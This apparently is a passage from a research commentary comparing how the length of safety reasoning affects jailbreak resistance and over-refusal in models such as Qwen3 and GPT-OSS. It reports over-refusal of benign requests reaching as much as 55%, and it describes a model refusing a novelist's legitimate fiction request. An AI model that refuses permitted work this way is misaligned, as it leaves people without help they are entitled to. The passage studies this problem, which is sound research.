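Short reasoning and a simple checklist worked about as well as traces more than twice as long. The longer traces mostly added other readings of the request, such as that the user might just be curious, and these rarely changed the verdict. Removing the reasoning altogether made Qwen3-14B very resistant to PAIR but cut its score on a programming test from 64% to 26%, and it barely protected the 7-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety needs some reasoning, but much less elaborate reasoning than mathematics does.

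That conclusion is well supported for the requests they tested, which came from 50 openly harmful questions, either plain or rewritten by an attack. It probably doesn't extend to harm scattered through a long text, where GPT-OSS-20B became much safer at higher effort. It also doesn't cover unclear requests, where an alternative reading may be correct. A model that has learned never to consider the fictional frame would be little help to a novelist who wants a convincing poisoning scene. The over-refusal test wouldn't detect this problem, because its questions resembled the 100 benign training examples, which also came from XSTest. Without those examples, over-refusal reached as much as 55%, similar to the collapse Kim and colleagues saw when they trained on harmful prompts alone.

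The explanations given for RAPO and the shorter traces conflict more than the methods themselves. Both methods teach a model to judge the request before starting the task and discourage it from mixing the two. RAPO's longest safety paragraphs need only about nine sentences, close to the length of GPT-4o's short traces. The order and content of the safety thinking could therefore explain most of the gains in both studies, and length only a small part. Wei and colleagues could test this by repeating RAPO with a safety paragraph of the same length for every request. If the harmful-response rate on complex requests stayed near 7% in Qwen3-8B, matching length to risk would be unnecessary.
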